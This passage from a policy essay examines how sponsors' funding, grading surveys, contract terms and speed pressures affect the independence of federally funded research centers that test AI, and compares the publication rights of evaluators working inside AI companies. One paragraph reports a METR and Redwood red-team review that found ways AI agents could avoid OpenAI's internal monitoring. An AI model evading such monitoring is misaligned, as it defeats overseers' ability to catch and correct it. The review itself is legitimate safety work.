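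GAO's 2022 audit covered all ten defense centers and concluded that the research office was not guaranteed to see yearly information on their performance. The office had asked the centers' sponsors for spending data on individual projects, which could reveal duplicated work, but some sponsors sent less detailed figures in an old format. The Pentagon agreed to require yearly performance information in its next policy update.

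The audit also found that most sponsors measure a center's performance by surveying the offices that ordered the work about matters such as responsiveness, timeliness and quality. One sponsor said that a score of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion of whether the center needs to take corrective action. If a center reports that a program's AI is unsafe, the program's own managers may grade the center, and they may mark it down as unhelpful. GAO does not report a case of retaliation, but a sponsor could not tell from the survey alone whether a low score reflected a poor test or an unwelcome result.

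Sponsors must also consider whether someone else could do the work. SEI's sponsor asked 91 offices that used the institute what alternatives they had considered, and the offices concluded that none was feasible. Lincoln's sponsor used a panel of independent technical experts, whose judgment is better evidence because they were not the laboratory's customers.

The Navy made the most extensive search for alternatives to its own study center, the Center for Naval Analyses. A consultant identified 1,645 possible alternatives and narrowed them to 21. All 21 could do the work in their own fields, but the Navy kept its center because no other organization could cover the full range, which includes studies of ship maintenance and officers' pay. An established center will nearly always pass a test that requires one organization to do everything it already does. An agency that needs one AI system tested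 does not need that range.

In more than half of the ten documents justifying contracts awarded without competition, sponsors cited the center's independence and freedom from conflicts of interest. Independence is thus one of the main reasons for protecting the centers from competitors, yet sponsors collect little evidence of it beyond conflict-of-interest checks and their own offices' opinions.

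GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined two centers that work for the Department of Homeland Security, one run by MITRE and one by RAND. The department had committed more than $3 billion to its federally funded research and development centers since 2004. Response rates to its user surveys ranged from 43% to 100%, and officials had not analyzed whether the low rates distorted the results.

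A survey that many users don't answer could easily overstate their satisfaction with a center. If 43 of 100 users reply and 39 of them are satisfied, the center appears to satisfy 91% of its users. If only half of the other 57 are satisfied, the true figure is about 68%.

The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in early 2026. One was to check the centers' proposed projects for overlap with research that other parts of the department fund. In January 2026 the department instead awarded a contract that requires one of the centers to identify redundant projects where possible. GAO did not accept this as a solution, partly because the check would not cover every project. Under the contract, the center would also have to advise against work that it might be paid to do.

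More oversight would not necessarily make the centers more independent. Gallo describes a 2013 report in which three think tanks complained that Energy Department officials were approving and rechecking decisions that laboratory managers should make. A sponsor needs enough information to notice bad work, but the more of a center's decisions it controls, the closer the center's advice comes to the sponsor's own opinion.

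### MITRE's losses in 2025

An agency can cut a center's funding without closing it. Between late January and March 24, 2025, federal agencies canceled 11 MITRE contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, put the savings at $28.5 million, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025). That figure may be unreliable because reporters had found many errors in DOGE's data.

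The canceled work was for the National Institutes of Health, the Internal Revenue Service, another Treasury bureau, the Social Security Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and two parts of Homeland Security. On April 2, MITRE notified Virginia that it would lay off 442 people, about 4% of its 10,000 employees, by June 3. The layoffs would be in McLean, where MITRE has its AI assurance lab. Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) counted 2,425 planned job losses at 13 federal contractors in Maryland and Virginia.

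Two weeks later, MITRE warned that funding was about to run out for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws it runs for the cybersecurity agency CISA. Security teams around the world use the catalogue's numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE said if the contract lapsed, it would add no new entries and the website would eventually shut down.

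The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reported that CISA used an option to extend the $57.8 million contract to March 16, 2026. It did so on the evening of April 15, the day before the contract was due to expire. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, denied that there had been a funding problem and said officials had resolved a "contract administration issue" in time. A MITRE vice president, however, said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the program going.

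Whichever account is right, users learned that a service they relied on could stop because of one agency's paperwork. Several members of the catalogue's board announced a nonprofit foundation to take it over, citing long-standing worries that a worldwide resource with a single government sponsor might not be neutral. The European Union also launched its own database of flaws.

In January 2026 the board learned that the CVE program had money well beyond March. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and reportedly moved the catalogue to a protected part of the budget, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. Board members could not see the full terms. The new arrangement makes a sudden lapse less likely, but the program still depends on CISA.

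MITRE's defense work fared better. GovCon Wire reported in June 2025 that the Air Force had added $101.1 million to the contract for MITRE's defense center, more than three times what DOGE said it had saved. Having many sponsors therefore gave MITRE some protection, although MITRE could not simply use the new money for the canceled health or tax work.

There is no public evidence that these losses changed any of MITRE's findings, or that an agency canceled a contract because it disliked a finding. The stated purpose of the cuts was to save money, and they hit many other contractors. MITRE has kept publishing work on AI, including its aviation benchmark in September 2025. But that benchmark does not criticize a sponsor's system, so it is weak evidence about whether MITRE has become more cautious. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if an engineer had softened a private report in 2025 to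 protect the next year's funding.

### When the sponsor is in a hurry

A sponsor can also weaken a test by rushing it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued several memos meant to speed up the military's use of AI. In the main one, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not entirely do what people intend. He called for making new commercial models available within 30 days of public release. He also told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification, and provided for waiving requirements not set by statute.

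The rules on how defense centers choose and design tests mostly come from regulations and department policy, which officials can change or waive more easily than a statute. The Department of Defense has already let its research office, which sponsors Lincoln, SEI and MITRE's largest center, consider exceptions to FFRDC rules that do not come from a statute. That office now has a strong interest in speed because its head, Emil Michael, has also overseen the Pentagon's AI office since August 2025 and is responsible for getting AI to the troops quickly.

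This kind of pressure can affect a test without changing the wording of the report. If a center has time for only 100 trials instead of 300, a perfect result supports the claim that a system fails in less than about 3% of uses, instead of 1%. A busy commander may notice only that the system passed. Sponsors also set priorities for the centers' limited staff time, so an official could postpone a slow test in favor of more urgent work without rejecting any finding.

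Faster tests make sense because suppliers replace commercial models so often. For software that drafts routine memos, a short test followed by close monitoring may be safer than a long test of an obsolete version. The case for speed is much weaker for a weapon, because the first serious failure in use may kill someone. There is no public evidence that the January memos have led a center to shorten an AI test or change its result.

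The Pentagon has meanwhile shrunk an office that evaluates weapons independently of program offices. By law, the director of operational test and evaluation reports directly to the defense secretary and sends Congress a yearly report on how weapons perform in realistic conditions. FFRDCs have no comparable right to take their findings to Congress. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

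The office is also a customer of the centers. GAO lists it among the offices that order work from the Center for Naval Analyses, and the 2019 audit mentions operational test work at the Institute for Defense Analyses. With fewer staff, the office may need outside experts more, but it will have less time to tell them what to look for and question their answers. The effect on AI testing is not yet clear.

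### Terms for evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently given nonprofit evaluators some stronger publication rights than the Pentagon gives defense centers. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

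In November 2026, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Who decides to publish? | What can the other side remove? | Can it stop or delay publication? |
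|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-funded work at the centers | Defense officials | Classified, controlled and company-confidential material | Yes |
| RAND's work for the Army | Army officials, after review | The same kinds of material | Yes, on limited grounds |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Narrow redactions | No veto |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | The evaluators | Confidential information | It can ask for a delay |

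These rights have had one serious test, METR's publication of *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* on October 22, 2026. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when their review began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. None of the hosts' public work describes a failure in a named government AI system in as much detail.

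The company evaluators do less well on the other questions. The companies built the models, control access to them, and agreed to let the evaluators in. They could presumably refuse next time, while an FFRDC usually has a multiyear agreement. The evaluators' independence also depends heavily on who decides whether a redaction is narrow.

The Pentagon could not adopt these terms unchanged, because they would let a private evaluator publish a missile's weaknesses. But it could adopt the rule that officials may remove specific material without blocking the rest of a report. A center could then publish that a drone's software had failed a weather test and leave out the conditions and the error rate.

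### The case for a trusted insider

A serious argument for the present model is that officials may tell an insider things they would hide from a critic. Suppose the manager of an Army drone program suspects that its software fails in snow. If any tester can publish the result, she may delay the test until after the next budget decision, or define it so narrowly that it finds nothing. If she trusts the tester to keep the result private, she has reason to hand over the failure records early, while the problem is still cheap to fix.

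The tester can also be blunter in private. An engineer in a meeting can say that the software isn't ready and that the training images are the likely cause, whereas each criticism in a public report may need legal review and a response from the manufacturer.

Some evidence suggests that officials act on such criticism. In a 2013 study of cost overruns in weapons programs, RAND concluded that the Pentagon needed to reexamine the assumptions behind its estimates. Officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in policy, management and training. The Air Force credited an earlier RAND study of aircraft maintenance with helping it save up to $300 million a year. These examples show that the centers' criticism can work, but not how often it does, because sponsors and RAND chose which examples to present.

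Insiders giving private advice may leave out what they assume everyone knows, as Lincoln's reviewers did with the missile sensor's faults, and someone without that knowledge may later rely on the report.

The need for candor is a good reason to keep drafts and early warnings private, but a much weaker reason to let a program office grade the people who test its system, or to let one office both review a center and approve its renewal. The Army could keep the snow result within the government while the manufacturer fixed the software, as long as the tester also sent the result to someone outside the drone program.
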